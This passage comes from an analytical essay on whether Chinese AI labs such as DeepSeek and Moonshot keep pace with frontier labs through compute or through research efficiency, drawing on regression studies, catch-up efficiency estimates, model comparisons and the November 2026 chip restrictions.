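| 15× | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 30× | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 50× | 0.7 | 2.7 |

A value of 1 means the two labs are equally efficient. The lowest growth rate roughly corresponds to fourfold growth in training compute and a 30% yearly improvement in algorithms. The highest corresponds to fivefold growth in compute and Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress.

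The relative efficiency includes anything the follower borrowed. If training on a stronger model's outputs cuts the compute needed threefold, as the evidence on distillation loosely suggests, that more than accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the follower's own methods could be less efficient than the leader's. The same saving reduces a factor of 4.1 to about 1.4, a small advantage that better research could explain. An eight-month lag therefore fits the view that spending decides who leads, while a four-month lag is easier to reconcile with the view that scarcity produced better engineering.

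The result also depends on the assumed tenfold gap in compute. If the leader has 20 times as much as the follower, every figure in the table doubles. Scaling01 thinks American labs' true lead could be about a month longer because their more thorough safety testing delays releases. At 15-fold growth, lengthening the lag from eight months to nine lowers the follower's relative efficiency from 1.6 to 1.3.

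### Tests that would settle the size of the gap

The most informative test would have two halves of equal difficulty, one public for some months and one secret. If a model's score dropped much more than its rivals' from the public half to the secret half, that would be direct evidence of tuning. Comparing scores on PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified can't show this because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. In mathematics, new contest problems written after all the compared models came out would serve the same purpose.

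Each domain also needs several held-out tests, so that no single benchmark gets a fifth of the weight. The tests should include software and research tasks that take people days, because V4-Pro and K3 have fallen furthest behind on long tasks. Testers should run every model at several token budgets, with the best agent software available for it, and report how scores rise with tokens and cost. If V4-Pro's scores kept rising after GPT-5.5's had levelled off, part of the eight-month lag would be a result of the token budget.

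An organisation with no stake in export controls or in any of the labs could commit in advance to which tests it will use and how much each one counts, then publish the questions once it retires them. Labs could help by disclosing when each model finished training, so that readers could tell a lag in capability from a delay in release.

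## What comparisons across hundreds of models show

The low-cost models are famous because they did well, so a fairer test needs a large sample that includes mediocre models. In February 2026, MIT researchers Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson published a study of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examines whether some developers have techniques, data or skills that let them get more from their compute than others.

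### The MIT regression

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They fitted this equation:

ln(yᵢ ÷ (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(Cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

- yᵢ is the score of model i as a fraction. The left side turns it into log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. Unlike a percentage, log-odds have no ceiling.
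- β₀ is a constant.
- Cᵢ is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The slope β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%.
- δₜ is the effect of the release period. The study has three periods, beginning in October 2022, October 2023 and July 2024, and measures the later two against the first.
- νⱼ is the effect of the developer. Ten major developers have their own effects, measured against a group of small developers.
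- εᵢ is whatever remains, such as the choice of fine-tuning data for one particular model.

An effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(effect ÷ β), where β is the slope. The effect of the last period is 0.692, for example, and 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

### Compute at the frontier and elsewhere

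The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2%, and the best of the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold, which alone would predict a rise of 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3, but the model-specific term subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

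Across all 809 models, compute explains much less of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues added compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and the period for about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models.

This last part is large even within one company. Among the major developers' models, after adjusting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it would need 186 times as much, perhaps because some developers train specifically for mathematics.

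Such a wide spread makes any single comparison weak evidence. A threefold yearly improvement in efficiency would still leave a factor of about 7 unexplained in DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread found on MMLU-Pro, about a third of random pairs of models would differ by at least that much. The share for flagship models is probably lower, since the sample includes many small and specialised ones.

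The shared progress of 7.5× works out to about 3.5× a year, but all the measured progress came before mid-2024, because the effect of the middle period (0.702) is slightly above that of the last. Among the ten major developers alone, the total falls to 2.2× and is not statistically significant. Much of the shared progress may therefore have come from smaller developers adopting better methods.

### DeepSeek at 2.3×, Microsoft at 60×

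DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, the lowest figure of the ten, while Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency is undeserved.

Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression separately on the smaller and larger halves of the major developers' models. The last two columns show those results as efficiency relative to DeepSeek.

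| Developer | All models, relative to small developers | Smaller models, relative to DeepSeek | Larger models, relative to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 | 20 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 13 | – | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | 10 | – | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | – | 2.4 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |

Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek is 20-fold among smaller models and almost disappears among larger ones. Microsoft is best known for its small Phi models, which were trained largely on text written by OpenAI's models. The regression counts the compute used to train Phi but not the compute used to train these teacher models, so Microsoft's estimated advantage includes capability that OpenAI paid to develop. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the factors that a developer's effect may include.

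Nvidia's figure of about 61× has the same problem. The study puts its Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

For DeepSeek, the error is probably in the opposite direction. The study lists V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using its total parameters rather than its active ones. This overstates V3's compute 18-fold and understates its efficiency by the same factor. The effect on DeepSeek's average depends on how many of its other models in the sample are mixtures of experts. Some closed American models are probably mixtures of experts too, so correcting every model might not change the ranking much.

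DeepSeek's figure is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 8, even if we treat the slope as exact. OpenAI's range is far wider, so we can't tell from the regression which of the two is more efficient. But the regression does suggest that, among larger models, DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta, which is consistent with the comparison of V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

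A developer's advantage can also come from data that others can't get. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The author replies that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. If that explains the result, what looks like research skill was partly access to a large private collection of books.

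### How far to trust the 80–90%

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues took 16 compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI and put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a twentieth of that, the conclusion would be weaker but still hold, with compute growth accounting for about three-quarters of the gain since Llama 2 70B instead of all of it.

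As a check, they repeated the analysis without those 16 models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the top scorer at 73.2%, and reported that compute still dominates. V3's score is 1.84 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds, and with the inflated compute figure for V3, compute growth accounts for 1.5 of that. But V3's pre-training took only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B's, which at the same slope accounts for just 0.47, or about a quarter of the rise. So in the one version of the frontier comparison that doesn't rely on guesses about closed models, most of the gain came from something other than V3's own training compute.

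The percentages also depend on an arbitrary starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Starting from a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of V3's compute, reproduces the published shares of 77% and 88%. Starting from 10²² FLOP would give about 52% and 81%.

Even a correct estimate of the share of variation that compute explains is not the share that compute caused, because it depends on how much compute varied between models. If every developer had used the same amount, compute would explain none of the variation, even if more compute would have raised scores. In this sample, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, so compute could explain much of the difference in scores.

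Developers don't choose their compute at random, either. A lab usually tests a method on small models before paying for a large run, so its largest models also tend to have its best methods and data. The developer term adjusts only for advantages that stay constant over the whole period, so the slope may be too steep because it includes some gains that came from research. Errors in the compute estimates tend to flatten the slope instead, which understates the value of compute and exaggerates every efficiency factor, because each factor has the slope in its denominator.

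Of the 809 entries in the sample, 770 come from only 211 base models. Many are therefore fine-tuned versions of the same model, which makes the sample less varied than its size suggests. Mertens and colleagues mostly count pre-training compute, and they exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data omit the compute such models use when answering. Adding those ten makes progress at the frontier look less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they include none of the later near-frontier models from Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax.

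### The fall in the cost of catching up

For a lab with little compute, the average model matters less than the one that reaches a given level with the least compute. In the MIT data, the least compute with which a major developer reached an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. But the major developers' record was set by Minitron, which was distilled from a larger model, and the 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train that teacher.

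MIRI's December 2025 analysis tracks such records more systematically, using the Artificial Analysis index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it fits a trend line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median fall in the compute needed is 16-fold a year, and individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. An average weighted by how reliable the author judges each level to be gives about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

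Two Alibaba models are an example of such a fall. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. That is an elevenfold reduction in training compute, or about 46-fold a year. However, Alibaba had trained the newer model on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. The newer model also wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, so some of the computation moved from training to use.

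Critics objected that inefficient models drove MIRI's result. Meta and xAI are widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for weaker methods when they trained Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If such a model is the first to reach a capability level, the next few to reach it will look like dramatic improvements in efficiency. Rerunning the analysis without these two models lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so the critic who had raised the point withdrew it.

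Other objections are harder to answer. The data leave out many closed models because good compute estimates aren't available. OpenAI's o1 may well have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would make the later fall less steep. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week after Grok 3 with what seems to have been far less compute, a difference too large to attribute to a week of algorithmic progress. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold a year underestimates how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, and forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year, compared with the author's 20-fold.

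Noise is a particular problem for a method that selects record-setters. Even if nothing improved over time, the most efficient of 50 models would typically need only about a fifth as much compute as the most efficient of 5, assuming models vary in efficiency as widely as the major developers' models do in the MIT data. As more labs release models, the record for least compute therefore falls through luck and measurement error as well as progress.

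### A check that leaves out distilled models

Ho and colleagues used their combined scale of 38 benchmarks to estimate efficiency in a way that relies less on individual records. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where k measures the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the model's methods and data. To separate the two, they estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, excluding those they knew to be distilled. At a fixed capability, compute therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

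The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because the three generations give different values of k. Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall per year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7 to 3.5, but this probably understates progress. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to compute.

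Adding the distilled models back changes the estimated rate from about sixfold to about fivefold, well within the margin of error. If distillation accounted for most of the measured progress, the rate should have risen. This suggests that efficiency among frontier models has improved for other reasons too. The test is weak, though, because labs often don't disclose distillation, so some of the models treated as undistilled may have been distilled. MIRI's author also argues that excluding distilled models makes no sense when measuring catch-up, since followers will distill from whatever models are available.

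Ho and colleagues also followed the cheapest models at each level of capability, much as MIRI did. They found a median fall of tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 400-fold, but they consider this method less reliable than their main one. The higher figure therefore comes partly from following the cheapest models, whichever index is used.

They also looked for signs of tuning by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading labs report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning may still matter for particular labs, but this result gives little reason to think it explains most of the progress across the field.

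### Why the estimates differ

Several estimates put efficiency gains at around threefold a year, but they measure different things, so their agreement makes the figure look more certain than it is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports an estimate for pre-training alone, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold gain each year.

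In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also find that better algorithms bring about a threefold gain a year, but in the cost of running models. The overall price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, though it fell 31-fold for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, whose prices competition keeps close to cost, and divided out the improvement in hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the threefold gain, because small models improve whenever their teachers do.

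Estimates that count only better training methods are lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed. An earlier estimate put the total gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold of that in small models. Much of the rest depends on scale. For example, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress because labs keep training larger models.

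The table lists the estimates from the narrowest definition of progress to the broadest.

| What the estimate compares | Yearly improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* |
| Pre-training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.4) | Tadepalli |
| Cost of running open models at a given score, adjusted for hardware | About 3× | *The Price of Progress* |
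| Compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, average model | 3.5× | Mertens and colleagues |
| Compute for a given capability, frontier models without known distillation | 6× (1–50) | Ho and colleagues |
| Lowest compute yet for a given capability | 10× (2–400) | Ho and colleagues |
| Lowest compute yet for a given index score | 16–60× | MIRI |

Most of the disagreement disappears if we separate two quantities. Frontier efficiency is how much more compute a leading lab would have needed to build its newest model with last year's methods. No lab runs that experiment, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller or older models. Catch-up efficiency is how much less compute somebody needs to match a level of performance that another lab reached a year ago. It includes the same improvements in methods, plus distillation, any tuning to known tests, and the benefit of knowing that the level is possible.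 Amodei's fourfold rate is a guess at frontier efficiency, and MIRI's 16- to 60-fold rate is an estimate of catch-up efficiency, so both could be right.

Catch-up can be slower when followers have no recent frontier model to learn from. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 at the time, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough split of 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from faster software. Without the hardware gains, the cost fell 100-fold, or just under twofold a year, with better data contributing the most.

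### The low-cost labs against the catch-up trend

Catch-up efficiency is the relevant benchmark for a lab that matches an older model. Suppose the lab has a tenth of the leader's current compute and matches the leader's model from eight months ago. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the older model took about a third of the compute the leader uses now. The lab has therefore cut the compute needed to match that model by a factor of 3.4 in eight months, or about 6-fold a year. This is faster than the average progress in the MIT data but much slower than MIRI's trend for the cheapest models. With a lag of five months, about what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K3, the rate would be around 50-fold a year, near the top of MIRI's range.

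By this standard, matching a frontier model eight months later with a tenth of the compute doesn't take exceptional skill, at least compared with other good followers. DeepSeek-V3 was more unusual. Even if the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, it used about half of what the trend from Llama 3.1 405B would predict, though this is partly because Llama was inefficient.

The comparison is partly circular, however, because the low-cost labs helped to set the catch-up trend. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, for example, held the record for reaching a score of 65 with the least compute on the index MIRI used. A lab that keeps up with this trend is about as efficient as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may be exceptional. Since the trend includes capability borrowed from stronger models, a lab could keep up through either excellent research or heavy distillation.

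## Whether a lab's results follow its compute

Comparing DeepSeek with Meta mixes the effect of compute with every other difference between the companies, including their staff, data and working habits. Following one lab as its compute changes removes some of those differences. If capability depends mainly on compute, a lab should gain on the frontier when its compute grows faster than the leaders' and lose ground when it grows more slowly. If research matters more, the lab's position should depend only weakly on how fast its compute grows.

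DeepSeek and Moonshot have both trained much larger models than the ones that made them famous. In November 2026, new US restrictions put Chinese labs at risk of losing compute, which may be a better test of whether a lab's results follow its compute.

### Two labs that scaled up

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 followed a year later. The table compares the growth in pre-training compute at the two labs, estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

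| | DeepSeek, V3 to V4-Pro | Moonshot, K2 to K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 16 months | 12 months |
| Total parameters | 671 billion to 1.6 trillion | 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 to 49 billion | 32 to 104 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 to 33 trillion | 15.5 trillion to an undisclosed number |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ to perhaps 1–2 × 10²⁵ |
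| Growth in compute | 3.0-fold | Perhaps 3.3- to 6.9-fold |

DeepSeek's increase came mostly from more text, and Moonshot's came at least partly from a larger model. The range for K3 is a guess, and the true number could fall outside it. The lower end assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, and the upper end assumes as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

Moonshot has not disclosed K3's chips or GPU-hours either. Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026) guesses that the company's resources are similar to DeepSeek's, with thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation but no large installation of the newer GB200 systems. At V3's rate of arithmetic per GPU-hour, 5,000 Hopper chips would need two to five months for K3's pre-training, so training it on thousands of such chips is at least feasible.

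### How much the added compute could explain

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this index. If the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from more compute and threefold from better efficiency), then 14 points are worth a factor of 15, and

growth in effective compute = 15^(gain in points ÷ 14)

V4-Pro scored 9.5 points higher than R1, which implies that effective compute grew 6.3-fold. DeepSeek's pre-training compute tripled, which leaves a factor of about 2.1 for better methods, better data and more post-training. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training compute accounts for almost 60% of the gain.

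K3 scored 11.2 points more than K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that Moonshot built on K2. This implies that effective compute grew 8.7-fold. Raw compute accounts for 55% to 90% of that growth on a log scale, depending on how much training text Moonshot used. That leaves a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 for efficiency gains, and Moonshot's own figure for K3, 2.5, is near the top of that range.

These shares depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the leaders' effective compute grows only fivefold a year, the tripling of compute accounts for all of V4-Pro's gain. If it grows 50-fold, the tripling accounts for about 40%. The calculation also omits post-training. DeepSeek's August update of V4-Pro scored 6 points more than the April version. If the company kept the same base model, all of that gain came from work that the pre-training formula leaves out, and pre-training compute accounts for only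 36% of the total improvement since R1.

DeepSeek also trained a smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, at about the same time as V4-Pro, with similar methods and almost as much text. Training V4-Pro took 3.9 times as much compute. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has more tokens to think with, and matches Pro on several tests of agent work, but does worse on factual knowledge and the most difficult agent tasks. This comparison avoids the differences in time and staff that affect the others. It suggests that a larger training run improves knowledge and reliability on hard tasks, while a smaller model can make up much of the difference in reasoning by using more tokens on each question.

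### The research behind K3's larger run

Treating compute and research as separate shares is also slightly artificial, because Moonshot needed new methods to train a model of K3's size on its hardware. K2 has 384 selectable experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, while K3 has 896 and uses 16. Sending each token to twice as many experts would normally double the traffic between chips.

K3 avoids this by compressing each token's internal representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the selected experts. Sending the compressed version to sixteen experts takes 57,344 numbers, the same as sending the full version to eight. Total traffic still rises because K3 has 93 layers, compared with 61 in K2.

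K3 also accepts a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as K2. In 69 of its layers, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which stores the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a simple correction rule. Before storing a new value, the layer checks what its memory already returns for the current key, then corrects the difference. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. Because the memory loses detail, the other 24 layers still attend to every earlier token, using the latent attention that DeepSeek invented.

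Another change lets each layer read the outputs of earlier groups of layers directly. According to Chen and colleagues, it multiplies compute efficiency by 1.25. If gains multiply, K3's other changes must together contribute a factor of 2 to reach Moonshot's total of 2.5. Nobody outside the company can break that factor down further. Leiphone's *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些* notes that Moonshot credits the total to architecture, data and training recipe together, without isolating this change's contribution.

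K3 is evidence that both compute and research matter. Moonshot used several times as much compute as before, and its researchers had worked out how to use it well.

### Keeping up and falling behind

Compute growth can also be compared with each lab's distance from the frontier. If a follower's efficiency improves as fast as the leaders', its lag should change by

change in lag in months = 12 × ln(leaders' compute growth ÷ follower's compute growth) ÷ ln G

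where G is the yearly growth in the leaders' effective compute, again taken as 15. At fivefold a year, the leaders' training compute would have grown 8.5-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, while DeepSeek's grew threefold. The formula gives an extra lag of 4.7 months. DeepSeek's measured lag grew by 7 months, from 2.2 for R1 to 9.2 for V4-Pro.

For Moonshot, the formula predicts anything from a 1.9-month increase in lag to a 1.4-month decrease, depending on K3's compute. The measured lag fell by 1.2 months between K2 Thinking and K3. Moonshot, which probably increased its compute faster than the other lab, held its position while the other lab fell behind.

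This is what the spending view predicts, but two labs are a small sample. R1's lag was also unusually short, so DeepSeek would probably have fallen somewhat further behind at any level of compute. Epoch AI tentatively sees the same pattern at the national level. It guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs has changed little, and that this is why the capability gap has changed little too.

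### Why thrifty labs chose larger models

Moonshot gave its reasons in K3's technical report. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company distinguishes compute used before deployment to train larger models on more data from compute used for reinforcement learning and for running the model. Open-model developers had advanced quickly in the second use, but most still used base models with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if everyone applied better post-training to similar base models, open models would converge while the best closed models pulled further ahead.

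Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that Moonshot's team blamed the widening gap partly on too little growth in pre-training, including its own, and that quick gains from letting models think longer had hidden this problem. Huxiu sees K3 as a correction to the strategy of catching up through distillation and reinforcement learning.

Moonshot had good reason to prefer a cheaper route, because it ran short of compute after K3's launch and had to pause new subscriptions. It has nevertheless stayed at that size. A lab that thought research could replace spending would hardly have chosen a model so expensive to train and serve. *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the next flagship to October.

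DeepSeek is raising its spending too. Huxiu cites widely circulated but unconfirmed notes of an investor meeting in which Liang Wenfeng said he would like to spend the company's money within half a year. Huxiu links this to a first outside funding round of about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), with another of the same size under way. The first round alone is more than a thousand times the reported cost of V3's training run. Because he was raising money, Liang had reason to sound ambitious.

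Z.ai instead kept the same base model from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 and put more compute into reinforcement learning, with longer and more varied tasks. Its founder, Tang Jie, argues that a lab doesn't have to change everything at once. This approach suits Z.ai because its customers often run its models on their own hardware, and a larger base model would cost them more to run. But Z.ai still increased its compute, since the usual formula leaves out reinforcement learning.

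More compute and better results can also go together because success attracts money. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, after its K2 model had become well known. A lab that has just found a good method can therefore afford a larger training run, and some of the improvement that seems to come from compute may come from the method.

### Expensive models with modest returns

Several of the largest training runs from 2025 did not produce the best models, so results do not simply follow compute. The compute figures are mostly estimates, because the developers disclosed little.

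| Model | What the developer disclosed | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | Neither size nor compute | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the MIT data, possibly far too high |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | Ten times the compute of earlier leading models | A few times 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 chips | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
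| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, announced April 2025) | 288 billion active parameters, and over 30 trillion tokens for the Llama 4 family | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual formula |

Grok 3 and Grok 4 were strong models, but disappointing for the amount of compute they used. Epoch AI thinks both were probably inefficient for their size. Within about a month of each model's release, a rival had matched it, apparently with far less compute.

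GPT-4.5 did worse in the MIT study than its estimated compute predicted. Its performance was what the study's regression would predict for a model trained with 1/44 of that compute. If its true compute was a twentieth of the estimate, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 2, which is ordinary variation between models. We therefore can't tell from the regression whether GPT-4.5 was a serious failure of scaling or a normal result with a compute estimate that was too high.

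OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA and 36.7% on AIME, while R1 had scored 71.5% and 79.8% a month earlier. Even if GPT-4.5's compute was only a twentieth of the MIT estimate, it was still about 50 times R1's. The extra compute didn't produce better scores because OpenAI had used it for pre-training, the older method, without the reasoning training that had just begun to produce large gains in mathematics.

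Meta announced Behemoth before it had finished training, and Epoch AI notes reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model. But its estimated compute was only about 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. An increase that small could not have produced a large gain by itself, so Behemoth, despite its reputation, is better evidence about Meta's methods than about the returns to scaling.

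These cases contradict the simplest version of the spending view, that the largest training run produces the best model, but they are compatible with the view that results depend on a lab's total compute. OpenAI had enough compute to train GPT-4.5 and still release GPT-5 less than six months later, whereas a lab with enough chips for only one large run a year would have had to wait about a year to try again. These examples are also subject to selection, because people remember expensive models that disappointed and cheap ones that impressed, and pay less attention to large runs that went roughly as planned.

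### The restrictions of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, a US rule restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Renting such chips had been one of the main ways around the earlier export controls. In April, Epoch AI named cloud rental and smuggling as ways for Chinese labs to keep increasing their compute. American labs have also tightened their defences against distillation, so Chinese labs may lose some access to strong teacher models.

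Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late and that Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double if Moonshot is cut off. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after K3, so doubling that gap would mean a new flagship roughly every six and a half months.

A longer interval increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Between releases, the lab's best model stays the same while the frontier moves on, so

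average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

With K3's lag of 5.1 months at release, the average rises from 6.7 to 8.3 months. Any loss of quality in the models would be in addition to that.

Unnamed sources may have reasons to exaggerate the damage, perhaps to win sympathy from regulators or to excuse a delay that had other causes. Moonshot's forecast of a slowdown is also conditional on losing access, and no one has yet measured such a slowdown.

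GLM-5.4, by contrast, may show that research can make up for scarce chips. Z.ai says the model's design lets it match far larger ones. That would be good evidence if independent testers confirmed it on held-out benchmarks and knew how much compute went into the model. A small model can take as much compute as a large one if its developer trains it on more text or for longer with reinforcement learning. Some of its ability may also come from distilling a stronger model.

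### A better test with its own problems

The restrictions are a better test than the earlier comparisons because the US government, not the labs, chose their date. Moonshot trains a larger model partly because it has money and a promising design, but it did not choose to lose access to overseas chips. The same researchers will be working before and after the change, with much the same data and methods, and anyone can write down predictions before the results arrive.

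The rule should also hurt labs that rented many chips abroad more than labs with their own chips in China, and the new defences should do more harm to labs that trained heavily on Claude's outputs. Researchers could compare how the lag changed across these groups, which would remove the effect of anything that affected all Chinese labs alike. Doing this properly requires figures on overseas chip use that the labs have not published.

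Without such figures, the effects of losing compute and losing distillation are hard to tell apart. If the rule halves a lab's compute, the lab falls about 3 months further behind by the lag formula. If distillation had cut the compute the lab needed by a factor of 3, losing it adds about 5 months. An observed slip of 5 months could come from lost distillation alone, from a larger loss of chips, or from some of each. Anthropic's counts offer one clue about GLM-5.5. Alibaba allegedly used Claude far more than Z.ai did, so if lost distillation were the main problem, Alibaba should have fallen further behind than Z.ai. But those counts cover only one American company's models.

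A lab that has stockpiled enough chips for its next model can finish it on schedule, so the shortage may not show until the model after that. Labs may also have started training runs early because they expected the rule.

Some of the slowdown began before the rule. Caixin reports that DeepSeek began limiting its free chatbot on 15 November, four days earlier. Users could no longer continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity, and the chatbot read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of long documents. DeepSeek said it made both changes because it lacked computing power. Caixin also describes slower model updates at several Chinese labs at the time. If those labs keep slowing down in 2027, part of the trend will have begun before the rule.

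Chinese chips are also improving, which makes up for some of the compute the labs lose. DeepSeek designs its models with domestic hardware in mind, and Huxiu reports that it may be seeking a chip of its own. If DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier stayed the same, better Chinese chips could be the reason, and the credit would then belong to spending on hardware rather than research on models.

Epoch AI points out that leading labs can use more copies of better models to speed up their own research. This could widen their lead over Chinese labs even if those labs lost no chips. A growing lag is therefore not enough to show that the restrictions worked. Researchers would also have to measure how fast the leading labs were improving.

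### What each explanation predicts for 2027

If better research can replace spending, Chinese labs should stay about 5 to 8 months behind at release, despite having less compute. Their published training runs should show efficiency improving faster than before, and the gain should hold on private tests. A compute shortage might even help by pushing researchers toward designs they would otherwise have ignored. GLM-5.4 would be an early example. If labs with excellent researchers and little compute kept falling further behind, that would count against this explanation.

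If spending decides who leads, the more slowly a lab's compute grows relative to the leaders', the further behind it should fall. A lab whose training compute stayed flat through 2027, while the leaders' grew fivefold, would fall about another 7 months behind. One that continued at DeepSeek's recent rate of about 2.3-fold a year would fall another 3 or 4 months behind. The labs that depended most on overseas chips should fall behind the most, and any that secured more chips should catch up again. The decline should show across many kinds of task, most clearly in factual knowledge and long, difficult tasks, where V4-Flash already does worse than V4-Pro.

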